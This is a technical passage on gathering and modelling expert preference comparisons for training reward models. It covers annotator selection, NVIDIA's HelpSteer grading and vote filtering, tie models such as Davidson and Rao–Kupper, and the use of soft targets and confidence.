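Barreto and colleagues propose a compromise between pooled and individual models. Their model learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons, then learns how much weight each person gives to every feature. With the features fixed, 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model to a new person, but the people were simulated and learning the features took about 60,000 comparisons. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary pooled model brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the model must distinguish between raters while it learns the features. Recording which expert gave each verdict takes almost no effort and makes it possible to fit such a model later.

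### Choosing the expert as well as the pair

A selection rule can also decide which expert sees which pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a reliability β for each topic and multiply the reward gap d by it. The annotator then chooses the better answer with probability p = σ(βd), and the information in the verdict is β²p(1 − p). At each step, their rule chooses the combination of pair and annotator that most increases the determinant used in D-optimal design, then updates the reward model with the verdict.

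A less reliable annotator can be more informative when a pair is easy to judge. At a gap of 0.5, an annotator with β = 2 provides 0.79 units of information and one with β = 1 provides 0.24. At a gap of 3, the figures are 0.01 and 0.045, because the more reliable annotator almost never errs on such an easy pair. Liu and colleagues' model treats non-lawyers as noisier judges of the same reward, not as a source of different views, so it doesn't support their conclusion that non-lawyers can provide valuable insights on legal questions. For scarce experts, the information figures mainly suggest giving close pairs to the most reliable person.

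In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, choosing both the pair and the annotator reduced the error in the reward model's weights to 1.25, compared with 1.48 when choosing only pairs, 2.16 when choosing only annotators and 3.30 when choosing neither. The benefit was much smaller on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where the rule chose among 14 groups of annotators. With 5,000 comparisons in batches of 50, the answers the reward model picked had an average human score of 69.7 when the rule chose both, 69.3 when it chose only annotators, 68.4 when it chose only pairs and 68.7 with random selection. The researchers had estimated the reliabilities from existing preference data, which a project starting with 100 comparisons would not have.

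The rule also assumes that everyone shares the same priorities. If most of a panel puts novelty first, an expert who puts feasibility first will seem unreliable, and the rule will tend to stop assigning pairs to that person. Before using it, a project should have its experts judge a few of the same pairs. Disagreement on close pairs is probably noise, but firm disagreement on pairs that each expert finds easy probably reflects different priorities. In that case, the project should decide which priorities it wants before collecting more comparisons.

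## Forcing a choice and grading its strength: NVIDIA's HelpSteer data

Bao and colleagues used two separate ratings to work out how much better one hypothesis was than another. For two public datasets of language-model answers, NVIDIA asked annotators directly how much better one answer was than the other. It also didn't allow ties, and it discarded votes that disagreed too much with the others.

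*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the older dataset, whose annotators were crowdworkers rather than specialists. Three to five of them compared each pair of responses and chose one of six grades. Grades of −3, −2 and −1 mean that Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, and grades of 1, 2 and 3 mean that Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better. The scale has no zero, but a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

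Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same grades for 40,476 new pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and recruited people with relevant skills for just over half of them. Annotators of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions needed a degree in a relevant subject. Those who compared code needed work experience in software engineering, and those in the multilingual pool had to be fluent in the language. These requirements are modest compared with the experience of GDPval's professionals, who averaged 14 years. A general pool without such requirements annotated the remaining pairs.

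### Ties under forced choice

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues forbade ties to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder at small differences. There is some evidence that this worked. The annotators had also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and when two answers had the same score, the comparisons still produced a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

However, some of those preferences may come from the instructions. Annotators for both datasets were instructed to choose the shorter answer when they considered two answers tied. If two answers are equally good and annotators toss a coin, the fitted reward gap is zero. If they follow the rule 60% of the time and toss a coin otherwise, the shorter answer wins 80% of the time, and the gap is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in its favour. The rule thus replaces random noise with a bias toward shorter answers, and it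 raises inter-rater agreement because everyone follows the same rule. A project that forbids ties could instead have its software pick a tie-break at random for each expert, so that the errors cancel.

Forced choice also doesn't eliminate ties. Some annotators picked a winner but wrote in their justifications that the two answers were equal. More often, annotators split over which answer was better. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the pairs that passed the first filter had an average grade that rounded to zero, and NVIDIA left them out of training.

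### From five votes to one label

NVIDIA turned the votes on each pair into a single label in four steps:

1. Keep the three votes that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three votes span more than two points.
3. Average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the pair out of training if the result is zero.

Suppose five annotators give the grades −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3. There are three runs of neighbouring votes to consider:

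| Three votes | Spread |
|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1 | 4 |
| −1, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The first step keeps the votes 1, 2 and 3 and drops the two votes for Response 1, including one that rated it much better. The remaining votes average 2, so a three-to-two split gets the label "Response 2 is better", a clear preference of medium strength. Without the first step, all five votes would have averaged 0.4, which rounds to zero, and the pair would not have entered training.

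The second step can drop a pair with four votes or fewer, but never one with five, however divided the votes are. The scale has no zero, so at least three of five votes must favour the same answer, and three votes on one side span at most two points. Adding annotators to a divisive pair therefore makes it more likely to be kept.

This procedure is expensive for a project that pays experts by the hour. NVIDIA dropped 10% of the HelpSteer2 pairs because their votes were too spread out, then 22% of the rest because their average vote rounded to zero, which left about 70%. At that rate, 100 expert hours, which cover 33 pairs at three votes each, would yield only about 23 pairs for training.

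### Agreement measured after filtering

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the closest three votes and dropped pairs whose votes were widely spread, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros. They interpret the final figure as good reliability.

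The filters would produce high agreement even if the annotators did not agree with each other. After the second step, three votes can be split between the two answers only if each vote is −1 or 1, because any other split spans at least three points. Those votes average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the fourth step removes the pair. The remaining votes on every training pair therefore favour the same answer and can differ only in strength.

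The second step would produce a high kappa even from random votes. If three annotators per pair chose among the six grades by rolling a die, their true agreement would be zero. After the second step, the expected kappa of the surviving pairs would be 0.83, or 0.86 without the zeros, which is barely lower than NVIDIA's 0.843 and 0.878. If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring grades, the expected figures are 0.76 and 0.77.

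The annotators agreed more than they would have by chance. Random votes would lose 72% of their pairs at the second step, whereas HelpSteer2 lost 10%, although some of its pairs had extra votes to choose from. But the raw 0.489 is the measure of how well they agreed. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues report kappas between 0.857 and 0.897, all calculated after filtering. The STEM and general pools scored 0.894 and 0.896, but these filtered scores don't show whether annotators with relevant degrees agree more than others.

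### Whether to remove disagreement

Filtering seemed to improve the reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, 2,985 tasks in which a model should score the accepted answer above a worse one. Their best ordinary training run scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they kept pairs with widely spread votes, and to 92.3 when they also used all the votes instead of the closest three.

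These differences are small. With 2,985 tasks, a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point. The checkpoint reported for each setup was also the one that scored highest on RewardBench itself. The benchmark contains only pairs with an accepted winner, so it can't measure how a model handles answers on which people reasonably differ.

Other developers have also found reasons to filter. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because its annotators, who were PhD students, could not agree on a winner.

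The case against filtering is that much of the disagreement is not error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied HelpSteer2 together with MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. Three of the HelpSteer2 authors were also on this team. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs were divided. (For HelpSteer2, they inferred the preferences from the separate helpfulness ratings rather than the six grades.)

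They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. In HelpSteer2, length played a part in 44% of cases, format in 32%, errors in an answer in 24%, an unclear request in 22% and aesthetic taste in 22%. Across both datasets, more than 75% of the disagreements involved style or an unclear request. The researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples, with kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

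For expert projects, the disagreements about errors may matter most. Suppose five doctors compare two treatment plans. Four prefer the clearer plan, with grades of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The fifth notices that this plan combines two drugs that interact dangerously, and gives −3. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three identical votes, so it labels the clearer plan slightly better and discards the vote of the only doctor who saw the danger. A strong dissenting vote from an expert is a reason to review the pair before discarding any votes, and the written justification may immediately show who is right.

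Removing annotators can also shift the results in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that excluding the least consistent raters of harmful content raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters scored single items, not pairs, and it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

One alternative is to train on the proportion of votes for each answer, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with both HelpSteer datasets. For the five votes in the earlier example, the target for Response 2 would be 60%, rather than the 100% implied by NVIDIA's label. A 60% target corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41.

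Training a model on every vote isn't enough to make it recognise pairs on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' predicted rewards was a sign of disagreement, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on all the votes scored 0.44 and 0.49. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread for each answer scored 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted annotators' preferences as accurately as the majority-label model. A project with 100 comparisons could hardly train such a model, but it can store every vote.

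### Three ways to use preference strength

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not account for preference strength. Let Δ be the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The margin loss subtracts m from Δ, as in the version Bao and colleagues used for research ideas. The scaled loss, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as training on a "much better" pair three times.

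The table gives the loss on a "much better" pair when the model ranks it correctly with a gap of 1 and when it ranks it incorrectly with a gap of 3. The last two columns give RewardBench scores for models trained from scratch on the comparisons and for models first trained on the helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Formula | Right order, Δ = 1 | Wrong order, Δ = −3 | From scratch | After training on ratings |
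|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(Δ) | 0.31 | 3.05 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 2.13 | 6.00 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | 0.94 | 9.15 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin loss is high even when the model ranks the pair correctly, because the gap of 1 is less than the required 3. The scaled loss comes mostly from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be more robust to annotation mistakes, since annotators probably make most of them on pairs with slight preferences, which it weights least.

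For models trained from scratch, using preference strength raised the score by 1.2 points with the scaled loss and not at all with the margin loss. The choice of checkpoint may account for some of that gain. When the team trained language models with the DPO versions of the three losses, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with margins of error of nearly three points. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later abandoned RewardBench, partly because the best models were exceeding 95% and partly because some of its answers could be guessed from superficial features. The case for using strength in training is therefore fairly weak. But an expert who has spent an hour on two documents can grade the strength of their preference in seconds, so a project can record it and check on its held-out pairs whether it helps.

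The losses also differ in how they resolve conflicting verdicts. Suppose the model is trained on many pairs of the same kind, and annotators prefer type A in 60% of them and type B in 40%. The table gives the reward gap in favour of A that minimises each loss.

| Grades given | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" on both sides | 0.41 | 2.3 | 0.41 |
| A "much better", B "slightly better" | 0.41 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
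| A "slightly better", B "much better" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

In the first row, the margin loss makes the gap more than five times as large, even though the annotators are just as divided. In the last row, the scaled loss favors the minority's choice, because the 40% of verdicts with a weight of 3 count for more than the 60% with a weight of 1. That is reasonable if the annotators in the minority have noticed something serious, but not if they simply use strong words.

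The numbers for the grades are also a free choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses equally spaced margins by default. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model INF-ORM used weights of 1, 3 and 10, so one "much better" grade counted as much as ten "slightly better" grades. A language model supplied the grades in INF-ORM's dataset.

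### Annotation companies with different habits

In HelpSteer3, the general, STEM and code pools most often chose "better", on one side or the other. The multilingual pool expressed weaker preferences, and its overall grades clustered around zero, as in HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI managed the first three pools and another company, Translated, managed the fourth, so Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. The multilingual requests also came from an older collection, ShareGPT, and may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

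Neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, who hedged, and the code requests also came from ShareGPT but received strong grades. The guidelines also changed between the two datasets. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tied the grade to the difference in helpfulness ratings, with "much better" for a difference of two points or more. Separating these causes would require both companies to grade the same pairs.

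Whatever their cause, such habits affect a strength-weighted loss. Suppose two pools judge the same number of pairs, and the answers in each pair are equally good but differ in length. The bold pool chooses the longer answer 60% of the time and always grades 2 or −2. The cautious pool chooses it 50% of the time and always grades 1 or −1. The ordinary loss averages the verdicts to 55%, which gives longer answers a bonus of 0.20. The scaled loss gives the bold pool twice the weight, which raises the bonus to log(1.7/1.3) = 0.27. In HelpSteer3, the typical grade in the general pool was only about 1.2 times as large as in the multilingual pool, which would make the bonus 0.22. Individual experts on a small panel could differ more than these averages do.

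Annotators' preferences also differed between the pools. Despite the rule that favoured shorter answers in ties, the winning answers were 9 to 19% longer than the losing ones in the three Scale AI pools and 4% longer in the multilingual pool. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a reward model trained on the Scale AI pools for reinforcement learning, the language model's average answer on one benchmark grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. With the multilingual reward model it stayed at 1,830. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the pools, because the first run lasted 430 steps and the second 90. Nobody tested how much the strength weighting contributed.

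Grading strength brings back the problem that comparisons solved for the eye specialists, because two experts who agree that A is better may still have different cut points between "slightly better" and "better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that the margin and scaled losses don't model how people assign grades, and proposes ordinal regression, which estimates the cut points from the data. In a simple version, the chance that an expert grades A "better" or "much better" is σ(d − c), where d is the reward gap and c is the expert's cut point. At a gap of 1, an expert with a cut point of 0.5 gives one of those grades 62% of the time, and an expert with a cut point of 1.5 gives one 38% of the time, although both prefer A equally often.

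A project could estimate separate cut points for each expert or company, so that a tendency to choose strong grades would not count as a larger difference in quality. If its experts judge different pairs, they would also need to judge some of the same ones, because an expert who often writes "much better" may have received easier pairs.

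## What a tie means: chatbot votes and expert readers

NVIDIA banned ties to make annotators look harder at small differences, but public chatbot sites allow them. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed language models, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of these votes: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on web searches and 30,000 on images. Between 30 and 40% of the votes were ties.

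Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the two players are equally strong, so they move the two ratings closer together. If the ratings give one model a 76% chance of winning and the visitor calls a draw, that model loses points in proportion to 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26. Tang and colleagues tested whether these updates help by going through the votes in order, predicting each one from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after a draw improved the predictions under all four rating systems, by a relative 0.5 to 3.0% on average, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. The absolute gains were small. With Bradley–Terry ratings, accuracy on the search votes rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

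Draws depended more on the request than on the models. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones (risk ratios of 1.37 and 1.35). If both models correctly name the capital of Peru, the visitor has no reason to prefer either answer, even if one model is much stronger. The gap between the two models' ratings barely mattered, though draws were slightly rarer among the 10% of votes where it was largest.

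Ties can still be useful for training a reward model, because a reward model scores single answers, while a rating describes a model across all requests. Two correct answers to an easy question may deserve the same score whichever models wrote them, so a tie can be an accurate judgment of the answers without showing which model is better.

### Four meanings of a tie

Suppose a doctor compares two treatment plans and calls a tie. The doctor could mean any of four things.

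| Meaning | Example | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Both plans are sound | Equal scores, both high |
| Equally bad | Both plans contain a dangerous dose | Equal scores, both low |
| Different but balanced | One plan is safer, the other easier to follow | Equal scores overall, unequal on each quality |
| Cannot tell | The doctor doesn't know one of the drugs | Nothing about the gap |

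The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap, so a tie cannot teach it whether both plans are good or both are bad. A separate "both are bad" option records the difference, but to use it the developer needs something more, such as a comparison of each bad plan with an acceptable one. (The section on order and fatigue looks at a rise in "both are bad" votes.)

*EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for edited images, trains on balanced ties. If one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better, the pair enters training twice, with opposite winners. From these two copies, a model with a single overall score learns only to score the images equally. It needs a separate score for each quality to learn what each image does well.

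The most misleading ties are those that mean "cannot tell". If a doctor calls a tie whenever a plan includes an unfamiliar drug, the reward model learns to score plans with the drug the same as plans without it. The project should give such pairs to another expert or leave them out. It can find them by asking the expert after each tie which of the four meanings applies. This adds seconds to an hour-long comparison.

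The rating scale can also cause ties. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests reward models on research ideas, reports that language-model judges scoring each idea in whole numbers often gave both ideas the same score in 40 to 60% of pairs, or more. Its own models, which give decimal scores, tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer.

### Ties from oncologists and psychiatric clinicians

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, asked three radiation oncologists with four to eight years' experience to rank outlines of abnormalities on chest X-rays. For each of 95 cases, all three oncologists saw one outline from the reference data and one from each of two AI systems, XFlow and ROSALIA, without knowing which was which. They could tie two outlines that looked comparable. Each ranking gave three pairs, for a total of 855 pairwise outcomes, of which 9.9% were ties.

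That is far below the rate in the chatbot votes, but expertise may not be the reason. Two outlines of the same lesion rarely match exactly, whereas two chatbots often give the same answer to an easy question. Choi and colleagues also used only cases in which an abnormality was present and both systems had outlined something, so the oncologists never compared two blank images.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, tested a reward model against three clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. The clinicians rated each answer for clinical accuracy, clarity and organisation, but didn't declare ties themselves. The researchers converted the ratings into "A", "B" or "tie" and took the majority label. Clarity and organisation each had only two possible ratings, so a clinician's ratings on either one tied whenever both answers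 passed or both failed, even if one was clearer or better organised.

| Quality | Pairs on which clinicians and reward model both had a preference | Agreement on those pairs | Agreement from always picking the trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 205 of 521 | 71.7% | about 69% |
| Clarity | 152 of 521 | 100% | about 96% |
| Organisation | 72 of 521 | 97.2% | about 95% |

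The agreement figures leave out every pair that either the clinicians or the reward model scored as a tie, which excludes 86% of pairs for organisation. The clinicians' average ratings for clarity differed on about 346 pairs, but only 152 were counted, so the reward model probably tied on many pairs that the clinicians could tell apart. In reinforcement learning, such ties mean that the language model gets no extra reward for the clearer answer.

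The last column of the table is a rough baseline calculated from the clinicians' average ratings. One answer in each pair came from a language model before training with this reward model, and the other came from the same model afterward. The clinicians rated the trained model's answer clearer in 64% of pairs and less clear in about 2.5%. A rule that always picked the trained model would therefore have agreed with them almost as often as the reward model did.

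### The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension that allows them in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another extension in 1970. Both use an item's strength π, which is e raised to the power of its score, so the reward gap between A and B is log(π_A/π_B).

In Davidson's model, with D = π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B),

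P(A wins) = π_A / D

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / D

In the Rao–Kupper model,

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_A π_B / [(π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A)]

The parameters ν and θ control how common ties are. Ties never occur when ν = 0 or θ = 1, and both models then reduce to Bradley–Terry. When ν = 1 or θ = 2, two equally good items tie a third of the time. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in quality between the items grows.

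*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each model. Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who perceives the difference between two items imprecisely and calls a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, log θ. Davidson required that ties leave the odds between the two possible winners unchanged. If A has three times B's strength, A should win three times as often as B in their comparisons that do not end in a tie.

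Choi and colleagues fitted both models to the 855 outcomes and obtained ν = 0.232 for Davidson's model and θ = 1.241 for the Rao–Kupper model. The gap between XFlow and ROSALIA was 0.70 in Davidson's model and 0.63 in the Rao–Kupper model, but both gaps mean that XFlow wins 2.01 times as often as ROSALIA. A smaller gap gives the same ratio in the Rao–Kupper model because ties remove a larger share of the weaker item's wins. Gaps from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

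### Dropping ties or splitting them

Many projects avoid these models by dropping ties or splitting them (picking a winner by coin flip). Either method can bias the reward gap. Suppose A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, so the true gap is log 3 = 1.10.

| How ties arise | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 52% | 30% | 17% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
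| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 60% | 26% | 14% | 1.44 | 0.99 |

In Davidson's model, A wins 3/(3 + 1 + √3) = 52% of the time. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 3 to 1, which give the correct gap of log 3 = 1.10. Splitting the ties evenly raises A's share to 67.5% and B's to 32.5%, which gives a gap of log(67.5/32.5) = 0.73. In the Rao–Kupper model, A wins 3/5 of the time and B wins 1/7. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 4.2 to 1 and a gap of 1.44.

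The difference depends on whose wins the ties replace. Suppose that without ties, A would win 75% of the time and B 25%. In Davidson's model, ties replace wins in proportion, 23 percentage points of A's and 8 of B's, so dropping them leaves A's 3-to-1 advantage unchanged. Splitting them gives B 15 points, about twice what it lost, which makes the gap too small. In the Rao–Kupper model, ties replace 15 points of A's wins and 11 of B's. B loses 43% of its wins and A only 20%, so dropping the ties makes the gap too large. Splitting them gives each item 13 points, about 2 more than B lost, which makes the gap slightly too small.

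This bias leaves A ahead of B in every case, so it matters mainly in reinforcement learning. It is also small when ties are rare. In the chest X-ray study, splitting the ties would reduce the Davidson gap between XFlow and ROSALIA from 0.70 to 0.62, a change well within the sampling error. But if 30 of 100 one-hour comparisons end in ties, dropping them also wastes 30 hours of expert work.

Forcing experts to choose has the same effect as splitting ties only if they choose at random when unsure. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge still has a faint impression when the difference is below the threshold. In the example, this impression favours A in 58% of the ties. Experts who followed it would choose A 75% of the time overall, which gives the correct gap of 1.10.

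The value of a tie option therefore depends on how experts use it. By the measure of information used for the retinal images, a forced choice between two equally good items provides 0.25 units if experts follow their faint impressions. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a known θ of 2, a forced choice provides 0.20 units if they toss a coin when unsure, and allowing a tie raises this to 0.30. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, allowing a tie provides 0.17. A project that does not know which model fits its experts can collect both answers by letting them call a tie and then asking which item they would pick if they had to.

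### Soft targets and ordinal feedback

A tie can also enter the ordinary loss as half a win for each item. This is a soft target, a label between 0 and 1. If z is the target for A and d is A's score minus B's,

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

If A wins, z = 1; if B wins, z = 0; and if they tie, z = 0.5. The loss for a tie is smallest at d = 0. The two discharge summaries from the first section have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so the model gives the first a 69% chance of winning. After a tie, training lowers the first score and raises the second, each in proportion to 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become about 1.11 and 0.49.

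On average, a target of 0.5 has the same loss as a coin flip, so it produces the same biased gaps of 0.73 and 0.99 in the example, but with less noise. If two items already have equal scores, a coin flip pushes them apart in a random direction, while a target of 0.5 leaves their scores unchanged. Choi and colleagues object that half-wins count one observation as two and discard the fact that the reader could not separate the items. The loss above avoids the double counting because its two halves add up to one comparison.

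In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended soft targets to graded verdicts, such as "better", "slightly better" and "same". They assumed that the average target for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, annotators could choose A 60% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, they proved that graded verdicts lead to the same result as binary ones when data is unlimited, and that they lower a standard bound on the error when data is limited.

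Half credit is unbiased only if ties reduce both items' win probabilities by the same amount, and neither tie model meets that assumption. In the example with strengths of 3 and 1, the average target is 0.67 under Davidson's model and 0.73 under Rao–Kupper, instead of 0.75.

Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest giving the grades a numerical meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. This definition may reduce differences in how experts use the grades, but it also changes the question from how much better a response is to how many people would prefer it. A specialist who sees a subtle error may be certain that one report is better and still expect most colleagues to miss the error.

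### Training with simulated ties

Experiments on training with ties have mostly used simulated ties. Three of the four experiments described here date from 2024 and used models that are now old.

Liu, Pan and colleagues compared four kinds of simulated feedback: two-level, three-level, five-level and the exact preference probability. Finer feedback made reward models more accurate, both on data like the training data and on other data. Including a certain share of ties also helped for a fixed number of training pairs.

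Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived the shrinkage that coin flips cause under the Rao–Kupper model and proposed a correction for forced-choice data. When they trained a very small language model with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, the correction raised its accuracy on test pairs from 53% to 60%. More accurate gap sizes probably don't explain this gain, because the correction never changes which answer is ahead. The correction also acts like a margin, which may have made a short training run more effective.

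They then had two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, label ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553, so the number depended heavily on the labeller. As the share of ties in the training data grew, a version of DPO with the Rao–Kupper model beat ordinary DPO by a wider margin. The judge in each comparison was the language model that had not supplied the labels.

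Chen and colleagues built ties from automatic scores. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model worse. Adding them through either tie model matched the quality of DPO on clear pairs alone and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. The results on summaries were similar.

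Their measurements also show a drawback of dropping ties that the worked example leaves out. The table gives the average reward gap in favour of the better translation on new pairs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version on both | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

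The reward model trained without ties often gave near-identical translations very different rewards, in either direction. Reinforcement learning on those rewards would push a language model strongly towards differences that do not matter. An expert project that drops its ties runs the same risk, because its reward model never learns which differences the experts considered unimportant.

A more recent test found no clear benefit from keeping ties as soft targets. *RENEW* (2026) used simulated preferences to train models that predict what happens next in simple puzzles. Over five runs with 10,000 labels, treating ties as 0.5 instead of leaving them out lowered the error in some puzzles and raised it in others, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. A pair tied only when both predictions had exactly the same error, whereas an expert's tie can have more than one meaning.

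## Confidence, repeated questions and response time

When experts do pick a winner, they may be anywhere from firmly convinced to nearly guessing. Asking the same question again on another day is one way to tell. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test within a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants recruited online compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their personal memories and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

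| First verdict | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers judged slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" pairs out of the 673 pairs with a winner.

The evidence for that decision is weak. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, but they come from only ten people, and the standard error of the difference is about 11 points even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent. Participants could also answer "about the same", which counts as a change if given on the repeat. Someone who answered the repeat at random, choosing a tie 18% of the time as in the main data, would match the first choice only 41% of the time, so 58.6% is further above chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

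If we assume that there were no ties on the repeat and that each person picks their usual side with probability p on both days, the formula used earlier for agreement between two experts gives p = 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better". In the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to reward gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. A slight preference is noisier but still matches the person's usual side 71% of the time, so a project that pays for an hour per verdict should keep such verdicts, perhaps with a lower weight, as in NVIDIA's scaled loss. The participants were judging which chatbot answers they liked, so these rates are weak evidence of how consistent doctors or engineers would be.

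### Confidence as a soft target

"Much better" expresses preference strength, which is different from confidence. An engineer comparing two equally sound bridge designs may only weakly prefer the one that costs 1% less, yet be certain that it is better. A doctor may strongly prefer one treatment plan but have low confidence in that preference, because the plan is far better only if the patient's kidneys are healthy, which the file doesn't make clear.

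The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this distinction, because the reward gap alone determines the probability of each verdict. If an expert is 75% confident that A is better, the developer can use 0.75 as a soft target, and the loss is smallest at a gap of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. For the engineer's 99% confidence, the gap would be 4.60, which is far too large for a 1% saving.

Overconfidence also makes the gap too large. If an expert says 90% but is right only 75% of the time, the implied gap is 2.20, twice what it should be. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives figures for 490 pairs, but the stated probabilities that A was better came from a language model, not a human expert.

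| Average stated probability | How often A was better | Gap from stated probability | Gap from actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.90 | −0.36 |
| 0.17 | 0.12 | −1.59 | −1.99 |

In the second row, the model leaned towards A in pairs where B was better slightly more often than A, so training on soft targets would teach the wrong order.

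Soft targets can distort the gap even when confidence is well calibrated. Suppose A is ahead by 1.10 in many similar pairs, so experts choose it 75% of the time, and they always state 75% confidence in their choice. The average target for A is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which gives a gap of only 0.51. The verdicts for B already reflected the experts' doubt, and the soft targets count it a second time. Using confidence as a weight on the ordinary loss is safer. If everyone is equally confident, the weights cancel and the gap stays at 1.10.

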